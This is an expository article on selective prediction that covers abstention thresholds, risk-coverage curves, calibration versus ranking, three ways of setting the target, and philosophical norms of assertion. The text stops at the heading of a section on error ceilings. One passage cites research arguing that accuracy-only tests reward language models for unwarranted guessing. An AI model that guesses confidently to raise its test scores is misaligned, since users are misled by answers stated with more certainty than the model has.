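# Choosing abstention thresholds with risk-coverage curves in selective prediction

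## How a confidence threshold trades errors for coverage

Selective prediction lets a machine-learning model withhold an answer. An ordinary image classifier labels every picture, and an ordinary question-answering system answers every question, even when its confidence is low. A selective predictor gives each candidate answer a confidence score and compares it with a fixed threshold. If the score is high enough, the user gets the answer. Otherwise the system abstains, for example by printing "don't know" or sending the case to a person. Older papers call this the reject option, and for models that sort inputs into classes the usual name is selective classification.

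Abstaining makes sense where a wrong answer is worse than no answer, as is often the case in medicine, finance or law. But the cut-off also blocks some correct answers. Whoever sets it has to decide how many correct answers to give up for the errors avoided, then check whether the trade-off measured on old questions still holds on new ones.

### The parts of a selective predictor

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, write a selective predictor as a pair (f, g). Here f is the model, which produces an answer f(x) for an input x, and g is a selection function. When g(x) = 1 the system gives the answer, and when g(x) = 0 it abstains. (Their most general version also lets g take values in between, and the system then answers with that probability. The yes-or-no version is enough here.)

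In practice g almost always comes from a confidence score s(x), a number meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be correct, and a threshold θ:

g(x) = 1 if s(x) ≥ θ, and g(x) = 0 otherwise.

The confidence score, which does not have to be a probability, can be the largest output of a neural network's last layer, the agreement among several models, or a percentage that a language model writes next to its answer.

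Two measures describe how such a system behaves. Coverage is the share of inputs that it answers. Selective risk is the error rate among those answers only. On a test set of N questions, if the system gives C correct answers and W wrong ones,

coverage = (C + W) / N

selective risk = W / (C + W).

These counts estimate averages over every input the system might meet. Coverage is the mean of g(X), and selective risk is the mean of ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X) divided by coverage, where Y is the true answer and the loss ℓ is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer.

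Selective risk is the fraction of a system's given answers that are wrong, so a system that abstains often can make few errors in total and still be wrong in half of its answers. If a system never answers, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) leaves selective risk undefined in that case. Coverage falls by the same amount whether the system withholds a correct answer or a wrong one, so withheld correct answers need a separate count.

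### Ten answers, ten thresholds

Suppose a model answers ten questions with confidence scores of 0.98, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.80, 0.74, 0.66, 0.55 and 0.40, and the fourth, seventh, ninth and tenth answers are wrong. Setting the threshold at each score in turn gives ten possible systems.

| Threshold | Answers given | Wrong among them | Coverage | Selective risk | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
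| 0.98 | 1 | 0 | 10% | 0% | 5 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 0 | 20% | 0% | 4 |
| 0.93 | 3 | 0 | 30% | 0% | 3 |
| 0.90 | 4 | 1 | 40% | 25% | 3 |
| 0.86 | 5 | 1 | 50% | 20% | 2 |
| 0.80 | 6 | 1 | 60% | 16.7% | 1 |
| 0.74 | 7 | 2 | 70% | 28.6% | 1 |
| 0.66 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 25% | 0 |
| 0.55 | 9 | 3 | 90% | 33.3% | 0 |
| 0.40 | 10 | 4 | 100% | 40% | 0 |

The risk-coverage curve plots the fifth column, risk, against the fourth, coverage. Risk stays at zero up to 30% coverage, jumps to 25%, falls to 16.7% at 60% coverage, jumps again, dips, and rises to 40% at full coverage, where the system answers everything.

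So raising the threshold does not always lower selective risk. In this system, raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 removes two correct answers and keeps the one error, so selective risk rises from one in six to one in four. A stricter threshold lowers selective risk only if the error rate among the answers it removes is higher than the selective risk was before.

A poor score can cause such reversals. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules from their mass spectra, links the fall in selective risk to a well-chosen score; a score that ordered answers at random would give the same expected risk at every coverage, here 40%. But a good score can also produce a jagged curve on a small sample by luck. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) guards against thresholds that look acceptable only by luck by accepting a threshold only if every stricter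 one also meets the risk limit on the test examples. With a limit of 20%, the thresholds 0.80 and 0.86 both pass on their own, but 0.90 fails, which disqualifies them. The system must then use 0.93, and coverage drops from 60% to 30%. That is a large loss if the error at 0.90 was a fluke, and ten answers are too few to tell whether it was.

### Calibration and ranking quality

A confidence score can be "good" in two different senses, so a wrong answer with a score of 0.90 does not necessarily mean the score is defective.

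A score is calibrated if, for every value p that it takes, the answers with that score are correct with probability p, or Pr(f(X) = Y | s(X) = p) = p. For example, 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are correct. Ranking quality is how well the score places correct answers above wrong ones, regardless of the scores' actual values. A common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly picked correct answer scores higher than a randomly picked wrong one, with a tie counting as half. The ten answers above contain 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, and the correct answer scores higher in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. *ShiftGuard* (2026), an evaluation of confidence scores for image classifiers, reports AUROC separately from its calibration measures because a score can do well on one and badly on the other.

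Ten answers, six of them correct, are enough to show that good calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for a useful threshold. If all ten get a score of 0.6, the score is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to accept. A threshold of 0.6 or lower accepts all of them at 40% risk, and any higher threshold rejects them all. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) make the same observation in *Calibrated Selective Classification* about a model that always outputs the average rate of the event it is predicting. If the six correct answers instead get 0.20 and the four wrong ones 0.10, the scores are badly calibrated, since the answers marked "20% likely" are right every time. Yet a threshold of 0.15 accepts all six correct answers and rejects all four errors.

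Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, conclude that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for good selective prediction. This is right, though calibration does make it easier to choose a threshold. If a score is perfectly calibrated, a threshold of 0.8 keeps selective risk at or below 20%, because at least 80% of the answers are correct at every score that passes. The user can read the risk limit off the threshold without checking any answers. With an uncalibrated score, someone has to find the right threshold by testing on labelled examples. The number of answers kept at a given risk depends on the score's ranking of inputs rather than its calibration, and *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) accordingly treats selective performance as a matter of how well the score orders inputs by likely correctness.

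Better-calibrated scores don't necessarily give a better selective predictor, because any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the risk-coverage curve unchanged. If every score in the example is squared, 0.80 becomes 0.64, and a threshold of 0.64 admits the same six answers that 0.80 admitted before. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) tested how much this matters in practice in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* They trained three networks on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes, and recalibrated them by temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities and can slightly change the order of inputs. Calibration improved, but the shortfall from a perfect ordering hardly changed. Averaging five independently trained networks, which does reorder the answers, reduced the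 shortfall most. Their main experiments used images, and their tests on language models were only preliminary.

If a model answers a fraction a of all inputs correctly, a score that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one has zero selective risk up to coverage a, and risk 1 − a/c at any higher coverage c. For the ten example answers, a is 0.6. At 80% coverage, the lowest possible risk is 25%, which the example score attains. At 60% coverage, the lowest possible risk is zero, but the example score has a risk of 16.7% because it gives one wrong answer a confidence of 0.90 and one correct answer a confidence of only 0.66.

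No real score can be expected to reach that bound, since some errors are unforeseeable. Fisch and colleagues describe a patient who has a 30% chance of developing lung cancer. The prediction "no cancer" is probably correct, but no score computed from the same scan could separate the 70% of such patients who stay healthy from the rest. A better score can still reduce errors substantially. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) compared two scores for classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One score was the largest value in the network's output layer. The other measured how much the output varied when the network was run repeatedly with random units switched off. At 60% coverage, the first score gave 10% error and the second more than 20%.

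Luo and colleagues trained a language model to state its confidence alongside its answer. They based the reward on where each answer ranked in confidence, so that a confident error lowered the reward more than a hesitant one. By their own measurements, this gave a better risk-coverage trade-off than training that rewarded calibrated confidence, which is some evidence that ranking is the property that matters.

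### From checked questions to new ones

The figures so far come from questions with known answers, and they apply to a new question only if it is the same sort of question. This condition is usually made precise as exchangeability, which means that every order in which the examples could have arrived is equally likely. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) point out in their textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that independent draws from a single source are exchangeable, as are draws without replacement from a fixed pool. Under exchangeability, the new question could just as well have been one of the checked ones. This no longer holds if the users of a medical system start asking about a disease that the checked questions never covered, and the table above is then no longer a guide to what happens at a threshold of 0.80.

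### From character recognition to language models

The idea goes back to Chow (1957), who treated the machine reading of printed characters as a statistical decision problem, with weights for errors, rejections and correct readings. His later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), gave an optimum rule for rejecting and a general relation between the error rate and the reject rate. Chow assumed that the underlying probabilities were known. El-Yaniv and Wiener dropped that assumption in 2010 and asked which combinations of risk and coverage a learner can reach from a limited number of examples. In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the framework to deep networks, with a procedure for choosing a threshold that meets a requested risk with high probability. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) continues this line of work with current language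 models, where the predictor f writes text instead of picking a class, which makes it harder to decide what counts as an error.

El-Yaniv and Wiener also studied the extreme case of a system that must never be wrong. They assumed noise-free labels and a finite list of candidate rules that includes the true one. Instead of using a confidence score and threshold, their system answers only where all the candidates that fit the training data agree. Under these assumptions its answers are always correct, and it abstains on a smaller share of inputs as the training data grow. However, for linear classifiers, of which there are infinitely many, they found a distribution of inputs on which any learner that guarantees zero errors must abstain on everything.

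Clearing a confidence threshold does not guarantee that an answer is correct. At a threshold of 0.93, the system in the example made no mistakes, but it gave only three answers. If one in five such answers were wrong in the long run, three correct answers in a row would still occur about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Even a selective risk of 2%, measured on thousands of questions, is an error rate for a group of answers, while the user sees a single answer, usually stated flatly with no percentage beside it. Some philosophers hold that a speaker should assert only what is certain, and others that knowledge is enough. Both views raise the question of what a system is entitled to assert when an answer clears the threshold.

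## Setting the target: error penalty, error ceiling or coverage floor

The table of ten answers gives ten possible thresholds, and the choice among them depends on the goal, which researchers state in one of three ways. An error penalty assigns a loss to each error, and the system should answer whenever the expected gain from answering exceeds the expected loss. An error ceiling sets an upper limit on selective risk, and the system should answer as many questions as it can within that limit. A coverage floor sets the minimum share of questions the system must answer, and the system should make as few errors as possible while meeting it.

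On the ten answers, these targets can lead to three different thresholds. If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses three, the best threshold is 0.93, which scores three points, compared with two at 0.80. With an error ceiling of 20%, the threshold is 0.80. With a coverage floor of 70%, it is 0.66, because answering eight questions there gives a lower risk than answering seven at 0.74.

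### A price on errors

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and an error scores −L. If an answer has probability p of being correct, giving it scores on average

p · 1 − (1 − p) · L.

This is more than the zero for abstaining exactly when p(1 + L) > L, or in other words when p > t, where

t = L / (1 + L).

The correctness threshold t is 0.5 for a penalty of L = 1, 0.75 for L = 3 and 0.9 for L = 9. When p equals t, answering and abstaining have the same average score.

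A test that doesn't penalize errors has L = 0, so t = 0 and any guess with a chance of being right raises the expected score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that accuracy-based tests reward language models for unwarranted guessing. They propose a negative score for errors, which can also be stated in the prompt for the model to apply.

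Some scoring schemes reward abstention instead of penalising errors. They give 1 for a correct answer, t for abstaining and 0 for an error. The expected score for answering is then p, so answering is again better than abstaining exactly when p > t. The two schemes are equivalent because adding L to each of the penalty scheme's scores (1, 0 and −L) and dividing by 1 + L gives 1, t and 0, and this rescaling doesn't change which option scores higher.

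Chow's rule uses penalties instead of points, with 1 for an error, c for a rejection and 0 for a correct answer. The expected penalty for answering is then 1 − p, so the system should answer when p > 1 − c, which means c = 1 − t. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) takes c = 0.2 as an example, which gives a threshold of 0.8. The system then answers whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. A score can therefore be inaccurate and still give the right decision, as long as it falls on the correct side of the threshold.

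This simple form gives every error the same penalty. *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis* (Pietraszek, 2005) lets the penalty depend on the kind of error. Suppose a security system incurs a penalty of 10 for missing an intrusion, 1 for raising a false alarm and 0.5 for sending an alert to an analyst. If the probability of an intrusion is q, the expected penalty is 10q for dismissing the alert and 1 − q for raising the alarm. Dismissing the alert has a lower expected penalty than sending it to the analyst only if q is below 0.05, and raising the alarm does only if q is above 0.5. The system therefore needs to be more than 95% sure to answer "no intrusion", but only more than 50% sure to answer "intrusion". A single threshold on the probability of being correct cannot meet both requirements, so the system has to compare the expected penalty of its answer with the penalty for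 abstaining.

### A limit on risk or on abstention

In his simulations, Pietraszek noticed that the costs he assigned to abstaining had a large effect on how many cases his classifiers left undecided. That is a problem if the costs are guesses. He therefore proposed two targets that do without a cost of abstaining:

ceiling: maximise coverage, subject to selective risk ≤ r*

floor: minimise selective risk, subject to coverage ≥ k.

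The literature calls the ceiling the bounded-improvement model and the floor the bounded-abstention model.

A coverage floor is easier to set than an error ceiling, which needs labelled examples because selective risk counts errors. For 90% coverage, the threshold is the score that 10% of inputs fall below, so it can be estimated from a sample of scores without labels. Pugnana and Ruggieri, in *A Model-Agnostic Heuristics for Selective Classification*, estimate this percentile from the training data, scoring each part with a model trained on the rest. On a set of census records, a target of 90% gave 90.4% coverage on the test data, with 90.2% of the answers correct. A target of 85% gave 85.0% coverage and 91.9% accuracy.

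An error ceiling can also be impossible to meet without abstaining on every question. If every answer has a 30% chance of being wrong, for example, no threshold lowers selective risk to 5%. *CHASE* (2026), which uses coverage floors of 80% and 90%, sets the risk of an empty set of answers to zero by convention. A system that always abstains then meets every ceiling, so a report that a system met its ceiling means little without its coverage.

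### Why all three lead to a threshold

Under ideal conditions, an optimal rule for any of the three targets answers input x when the conditional risk r(x) is below some cut-off γ and abstains when it is above. The conditional risk is the expected loss from answering x. When all errors count equally, it is 1 − p, where p is the probability that the answer is correct. *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty* (Franc and Prusa, 2019) proved that the error penalty and the error ceiling share this class of optimal rules. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) extended the proof to the coverage floor.

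With a coverage floor, the best system answers questions in order of risk, lowest first, until it reaches the required share. If a system instead answers a question with a 30% chance of error and withholds an equally common one with a 10% chance, swapping them lowers the risk and leaves coverage unchanged.

The ceiling works like a budget. Selective risk stays within r* exactly when r(x) − r*, averaged over the answered inputs, is zero or less. An answer with a risk below r* adds to the budget, and an answer with a risk above r* spends some of it. To answer as many questions as possible, the system first takes every answer that adds to the budget, then spends the budget on the answers that exceed r* by the least. The cut-off therefore lies at

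γ = r* + b, with b ≥ 0,

where b is how far above r* the system can go before the budget runs out. Under a penalty, γ is simply Chow's rejection cost c. A rejection cost and a target risk thus lead to the same cut-off when c = r* + b. But b depends on how risk is distributed over the inputs, so nobody can convert one into the other without data.

Whether the system answers questions exactly at the cut-off makes no difference under an error penalty, but it can matter under an error ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 5%, and half of all questions carry no risk while the other half carry a 20% risk. Answering only the safe half gives 50% coverage, and answering everything gives a 10% risk. The optimal rule answers the safe half plus a randomly chosen third of the risky half, which gives 67% coverage at exactly 5% risk. Franc and Prusa consider this effect negligible in practice, since few inputs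 usually fall exactly on the boundary. It would matter more for a score that takes only a few values.

The proofs assume that the true probabilities are known. In practice they aren't, but here too it is enough to rank the inputs correctly and then tune the cut-off on data. The equivalence covers only the form of the rule, and a 5% ceiling and a 5% rejection cost usually give different thresholds.

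### The last answer and the average answer

An error penalty limits the risk of the answer that only just clears the threshold, while an error ceiling limits the average risk of all the answers given. The two limits are easy to confuse because both are error rates.

If a system's probability of being correct is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a threshold of t on that probability gives a coverage of 1 − t. The error probabilities of the answers it gives are then uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 − t, so their average, the selective risk, is (1 − t)/2.

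| Penalty L | Threshold t | Coverage | Selective risk | Risk of the last answer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 25% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.90 | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| 19 | 0.95 | 5% | 2.5% | 5% |

An error penalty of 3 therefore gives t = 0.75, 25% coverage and 12.5% selective risk. An error ceiling of 5% requires t = 0.9, which gives 10% coverage. This threshold still accepts answers with up to a 10% chance of error, because safer answers lower the average. In the notation above, r* and b are both 0.05, and the matching rejection cost is 0.10.

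The factor of two comes from the even spread, and the gap can be much wider. Suppose nine questions in ten carry a 1% chance of error and the tenth a 41% chance. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%, so under a 5% ceiling the system may answer everything. One user in ten then gets an answer with a 41% chance of being wrong, and that is the relevant figure for judging whether that particular answer was fit to assert. With a penalty of 9, the system would withhold those answers, giving 90% coverage and 1% risk.

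Chow's relation between errors and rejections shows the same distinction. When errors as a share of all inputs are plotted against the share of inputs rejected, the steepness of the curve at any point equals the rejection threshold, here 1 − t, as *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates the relation. In the evenly spread example, raising t from 0 to 0.01 withholds one more question in every hundred and avoids almost one error. Raising it from 0.75 to 0.76 also withholds one more question in every hundred, but avoids only about a quarter of an error. As t rises, further abstentions withhold more correct answers for each error avoided.

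### When each target fits

A penalty suits a user who can express the cost of an error and the cost of abstaining in the same unit. If a wrong answer costs a firm $50 and a clerk's review costs $5, the rejection cost is 5/50 = 0.1 and t is 0.9. The decision on each question then doesn't depend on which other questions come in. But Franc and colleagues note that the costs often have no common unit. A hospital, for example, would have to weigh a missed diagnosis against an hour of a doctor's time. A firm can also misjudge its costs. If the clerk's review really costs $10, t should be 0.8, which would double coverage in the evenly spread example.

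An error ceiling is suitable when something external limits errors, for example a contract or a regulation. Pietraszek (2007), in *On the use of ROC analysis for the optimization of abstaining classifiers*, describes a security firm whose contract caps the cost of misclassified alerts. The firm's automatic classifier would exceed the cap on its own, so the firm looks for the smallest number of alerts it can send to a human expert and stay within the cap. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) addresses the same problem for language models, where the goal is to answer as many queries as possible within a risk limit.

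A coverage floor fits better when human reviewers are the bottleneck. In another of Pietraszek's examples, an analyst can handle only some of the alerts that arrive each minute. If 200 arrive and the analyst can read 50, the system may pass on at most 25% and must decide the rest itself. Floors also make systems easier to compare. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) point out in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* that, at a fixed rejection rate, evaluators can apply ordinary measures such as accuracy to the remaining answers.

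Some users want both an error ceiling and a coverage floor, and an abstention threshold alone may not be able to meet both. In the evenly spread example, 50% coverage comes with 25% risk, so a 5% ceiling can't be met at that coverage. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) addresses this by letting the system return a set of candidate answers. The method uses one threshold to select which inputs to accept and another to control the size of the sets, and it finds the smallest sets that meet both targets. The user gets the required coverage and error rate, but the answers are less specific.

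### Mistaking one target for another

Suppose a contract allows a 5% error rate, and an engineer sets the correctness threshold at 0.95 to comply. In the evenly spread example, the system then answers 5% of questions at 2.5% risk. It could have answered 10% and still met the contract, and more than nine in ten of the additional answers would have been correct.

The opposite mistake lowers the score more. With L = 3, an answer is worth giving only if its chance of error is at most 25%. If someone reads this limit on each answer as permission for a 25% error rate across all answers, the threshold drops to 0.5 and coverage doubles. At the correct threshold of 0.75, the system gives about 21.9 correct answers and 3.1 wrong ones per hundred questions, for a score of 12.5. At 0.5, it gives 37.5 correct answers and 12.5 wrong ones, for a score of 0, the same as a system that never answers.

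A ceiling is also a poor standard for single answers, because correct answers to easy questions offset errors on hard ones. Suppose we add to the evenly spread questions an equal number that the system always gets right. The same 5% ceiling now allows a threshold of about 0.63 instead of 0.9. The system can then give answers with up to a 37% chance of error, though it is no better at those questions than before. A penalty would leave the threshold unchanged.

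A coverage floor doesn't limit the average risk or the risk of any one answer. Suppose the questions become harder, so that the system's probability of being correct is spread evenly from 0 to only 0.5. If it has to answer a quarter of the questions, it will answer the quarter it is most likely to get right, and 56% of those answers will be wrong. With an error penalty of 3, it would answer none of the questions.

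## What a certainty norm asks and which target could express it

An engineer who picks one of these targets decides how many errors to tolerate or how heavily to count each one. Philosophers who write about assertion ask what a speaker needs before she may state a single claim without adding "probably" or "I think". Many answer that she must know the claim, and a few that the claim must be certain. A threshold can express such a norm only if one of the engineer's targets translates it fairly.

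### Knowledge, certainty and two senses of "certain"

The best-known proposal is Timothy Williamson's knowledge norm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* gives it as "One must: assert that p only if one knows that p". Williamson likens a speaker who asserts without knowing to someone who gives an order without authority. His evidence comes from how people talk. "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" sounds absurd, although both halves could be true. Philosophers call such sentences Moorean, after G. E. Moore, who drew attention to them. Listeners also challenge a claim by asking "How do you know?", even when the speaker never mentioned knowledge. Since nobody can know a falsehood, the norm forbids every false assertion, however good the evidence for it. Its defenders add that a speaker who reasonably believed she knew has an excuse.

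*Knowledge and Certainty* (Stanley, 2008) argues that evidence of the same kind supports a stronger norm. "Dogs bark, but it's not certain that they do" sounds just as odd, and "Are you sure?" is as natural a challenge as "How do you know?" The knowledge norm would explain this if knowledge entailed certainty, but Stanley denies that it does. We can say that a cautious colleague knows the answer though she is only somewhat certain of it, but not that she knows it though it is false. And after "I know that Bill came to the party", saying "in fact, I'm certain that he did" adds something, while "in fact, he did" does not.

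"Certain" has two senses here. A person is subjectively certain of a claim if she has the highest degree of confidence in it. She is epistemically certain of it if she knows it, or is in a position to know it, on evidence that gives it the highest degree of justification. Stanley states a norm of assertion for each sense and treats the epistemic one as basic for the sake of discussion. Vollet's *Certainty and Assertion* (2022) supports that choice with the example of a man whom a guru's book has wholly convinced that he is a cabbage. He satisfies the subjective norm when he says he is one, but that hardly makes his assertion proper. Vollet also relaxes the definition of epistemic certainty, requiring a high degree of justification that varies with context but is always at least as high as knowledge needs. He notes that the norm Petersen proposed in 2019 differs from his own in treating certainty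 as all or nothing and in adding it to the knowledge norm.

A confidence score resembles subjective certainty more than epistemic certainty. A classifier can assign 0.99 to a wrong label because of a quirk in its training images, and that score justifies the label no more than a person's unfounded conviction would. Calibration improves on this by tying the score to how often such answers are right. But this is evidence about a group of answers, and whether the translations below succeed depends on whether such evidence can justify asserting a single one.

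Stanley has a further argument that suits question-answering systems well, since their purpose is to tell people things. Someone who learns a fact from another person usually has a weaker justification for it than that person had. If the speaker only just knows the fact, the listener may not come to know it. A speaker who wants to pass on knowledge therefore needs more justification than knowledge requires.

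### Certainty as a condition for acting

Users often want an answer so that they can act on it. In *Certainty in Action*, Beddor defends a certainty norm on which, when a decision depends on p, a person may rely on p in her reasoning if and only if p is epistemically certain for her. To rely on a claim is to take it for granted. A shopper who thinks "the store is open, so I'd better stop by" relies on the store's being open. If she thinks instead that it is 99.99% likely to be open, she relies on a claim about likelihood, even if she then makes the same trip. Beddor treats these as different states of mind no matter how close the likelihood is to 100%.

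He argues that knowledge is not enough for reliance, using a case from Baron Reed. Hugo, who knows Roman history well, gets a jellybean for every correct answer, a painful shock for every wrong one and nothing if he stays silent. He knows that Caesar was born in 100 BC, but not with absolute certainty, and intuitively he should stay silent.

Hugo's payoffs amount to an error penalty. If one shock is as bad as 99 jellybeans are good, the penalty formula gives a correctness threshold of 0.99, so he should abstain at a probability of 0.98. This matches Beddor's verdict without appealing to certainty, which gives some initial support for using a threshold in place of the certainty norm.

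Another of Beddor's cases, adapted from Blake Roeber, is harder to explain with a threshold based on the stakes. People taking a survey must pick a true statement from each pair, and the prize is a keychain. One pair is "Boethius wrote *The Consolations of Philosophy*" and "Either 1 = 1 or Boethius wrote *The Consolations of Philosophy*". Someone who knows both should still pick the second, because it cannot be false. But with so little at stake, both statements clear any threshold derived from the stakes. Someone maximising their expected score would pick the second, but they would do so by comparing the two probabilities, without using a threshold.

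### Knowing that one knows

Some philosophers take certainty to be knowledge that one knows, a suggestion Vollet attributes to John Turri, among others. This would let defenders of the knowledge norm say that "it's raining, but I'm not certain" is odd because the speaker admits she can't tell whether she was entitled to say it's raining.

Vollet thinks the explanation fails. "It's raining, but it isn't certain that I know it is" sounds equally bad, even though its speaker may well know that she knows and lack only a third layer of knowledge. The need to check one's entitlement should also fade when little depends on the remark, but the Moorean sentences still sound wrong. Any general reason for requiring a second layer also seems to be a reason for requiring a third, a fourth, and so on. He concludes that the requirement should stop at the first layer.

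Williamson has an independent argument that a person can know something without knowing that she knows it. 3:16 AM's *Why Williamson's Account of Anti-Luminosity Has Important Implications For Educational Assessment* explains its central step. It concerns a condition that fades so gradually that a person can't tell neighbouring stages apart. If she knows at one stage that the condition holds, it must still hold at the next, because otherwise her belief was too close to error to count as knowledge. If she also knew that the condition held whenever it did, it would follow, stage by stage, that it still holds at the last stage, where it has plainly gone. So the condition can hold without her knowing that it does. If the condition is itself a piece of knowledge, she can have that knowledge without knowing that she has it.

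### Is certainty too strong a demand?

The standard objection to certainty norms is that people would constantly break them. Duncan Pritchard, whom Vollet quotes, expects the bar for "certain" to be high in every context. In one of his examples, Jenny gets off a train in an unfamiliar town, asks a well-informed local for directions and sets off. Pritchard thinks she knows the way and could pass the directions on, but nobody would call her certain. Turri points out that "Is it raining?" and "Do you know whether it's raining?" both work as a first question, while "Are you certain that it's raining?" usually doesn't, which is surprising if assertion requires certainty. Williamson grants that speakers dislike letting the standards for knowledge and certainty differ, but holds that when they do, assertion follows the standard for knowledge.

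Stanley concedes that nobody could meet the norm if certainty meant a willingness to bet at any odds, or a proof that would satisfy Descartes. He and Vollet reply that "certain" works like "tall", with a standard that depends on the conversation. In Vollet's example, a passenger whose plane has just landed looks out of the window and says it is certain that he is on the ground. A student in a class on scepticism looks at a table in plain view and says it isn't certain that there is one. Both go by what they see, and both seem to speak correctly, because the class has raised the standard. Vollet's norm therefore says that a speaker should assert something only if she meets the standard of certainty in force where she is speaking. In undemanding contexts, knowledge may be enough to meet it. Petersen's defence also draws on how linguists treat graded words, and Vollet regards their replies as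 complementary.

Jenny sets off promptly, which suggests that she is certain enough for the purpose. If she had doubts, Vollet would expect her to say "I was told it's this way". Pritchard also imagines being asked whether he is certain where he parked, and thinks he would be unlikely to say yes. Vollet thinks "Yes, pretty certain" would be a natural answer. Both philosophers rely on their own sense of what sounds natural, and Vollet invites readers to try the question on people.

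The defenders disagree among themselves about how context affects what is certain, and this disagreement matters more for a threshold than the one with Pritchard. For Stanley and Vollet, justification comes in degrees and context sets the degree that counts as certain, which has the form of a threshold. For Beddor, "certain" always means maximally certain, and context determines which possibilities count. "The store is open" is certain for the shopper while it holds in every possibility she has to consider. If she then wonders whether the store closed early today, that possibility starts to count, and the claim is no longer certain until she can rule it out, even though the probability that the store is open may not have changed.

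### The case for weak assertion

Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, reject both norms. In one of their examples, Liam thinks it 55% likely that John will bring Indian food to dinner, 25% Chinese, 15% Thai and 5% Italian. Asked what John will bring, he says, "He'll bring Indian." In another, Claire holds 500 of the 2,000 tickets in an office lottery, and 1,500 colleagues hold one each. Asked who will win, Jill says, "It'll be Claire", though Claire's chance is only one in four. Mandelkern and Dorst think both remarks sound ordinary, but they admit that some readers will balk at the second.

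They also use the Moorean sentences against the strong norms. A game-show contestant says she doesn't know when the Seven Years' War began. When the host insists on an answer, she says, "The war started in 1760." Both her admission of ignorance and her answer are acceptable, but she still can't say, "The war started in 1760, but I don't know whether it did." If each half is acceptable on its own, a ban on asserting what one doesn't know can't explain why the combination is odd.

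Vollet, discussing a similar quiz case, suggests that such a contestant guesses rather than asserts. Mandelkern and Dorst answer that this saves the strong norm only if someone can tell guesses from assertions without appealing to the norm itself. That demand is fair, and it applies to software too, because nothing in a printed answer shows whether it is a guess or an assertion. Mandelkern and Dorst accept, though, that a witness under oath should not say whatever she happens to think. A pub quiz and a medical reference tool could therefore need different standards, even if assertion in general requires little.

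If they are right, a high threshold does not fit much of everyday speech. On their account, speakers balance accuracy against informativeness. "One of the ticket holders will win" is far more likely to be true than "Claire will win" but gives the listener almost no information, and a threshold on the probability of being correct does not account for the difference in informativeness.

### Translation (a): every answer has probability t or more

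The most direct way to put a certainty norm into numbers is to require that each answer have at least a probability t of being correct. An error penalty leads to a rule of this form. This rule is the closest candidate to the philosophers' norms because it also applies to answers one at a time.

In the classic lottery case, a draw has a million tickets and one winner. After the draw, a ticket holder who hasn't seen the result asks whether her ticket lost. "This ticket lost" has a probability of 0.999999 and is worth saying under any error penalty below 999,999. Yet many people judge that she doesn't know it and that nobody in her position should flatly say it. Keith DeRose describes the same reaction to a lottery with 20 million tickets in *Knowledge, assertion and lotteries*. "It's probably a loser" sounds fine to him, but "It's a loser" does not. The lottery is one of Williamson's arguments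 for the knowledge norm, and *Assertion and Its Many Norms* (2017) concludes from that norm that a speaker can have excellent evidence for an assertion she has no warrant to make.

Raising t doesn't help. In *Knowledge and Lotteries*, Hawthorne (2004) describes a puzzle: people deny knowing that a given lottery ticket will lose, but claim to know ordinary things that imply it will. An office clerk with a ticket may say she knows that she won't be able to buy a mansion next year, which implies that her ticket won't win. A claim can never be more probable than something it implies, so if the claim about the mansion meets the threshold, the claim about the ticket does too, and no value of t can reproduce both judgements.

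Some philosophers avoid the problem by giving up one of the judgements. In *The Express Knowledge Account*, Turri leaves lotteries out of his case for the knowledge norm because he sees nothing wrong with telling people that they will lose. Mandelkern and Dorst agree. The certainty norm faces another difficulty, because DeRose also finds "It's quite certain that it's a loser" acceptable. Taken at face value, that would make the claim that the ticket will lose certain but not assertable. Beddor would have to explain this, since he holds that certainty is enough for assertion. The example doesn't refute Stanley's norm, which only makes certainty necessary.

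Setting t = 1 excludes the lottery ticket, but it also excludes nearly everything else. Beddor, recounting Peter Unger's sceptical argument, suggests that perhaps only logical truths and the thinker's own existence would meet this standard. No finite penalty L produces this threshold, because L/(1 + L) is always below 1. A system with this threshold would have to abstain on questions about dates, diagnoses and the contents of photographs, however much users lost as a result. If a program prints a score of exactly 1, that may be due to rounding.

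In one sense of probability, a threshold of t = 1 would still allow many answers. Williamson identifies a person's evidence with what she knows, so everything she knows has probability 1 given her evidence. But to apply a threshold to that probability, one would first have to establish which answers count as knowledge, which is what the threshold was meant to settle. Vollet adds that even Williamson ranks some claims with probability 1 above others, for instance those that a person also knows she knows.

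### Translation (b): selective risk is at most r*

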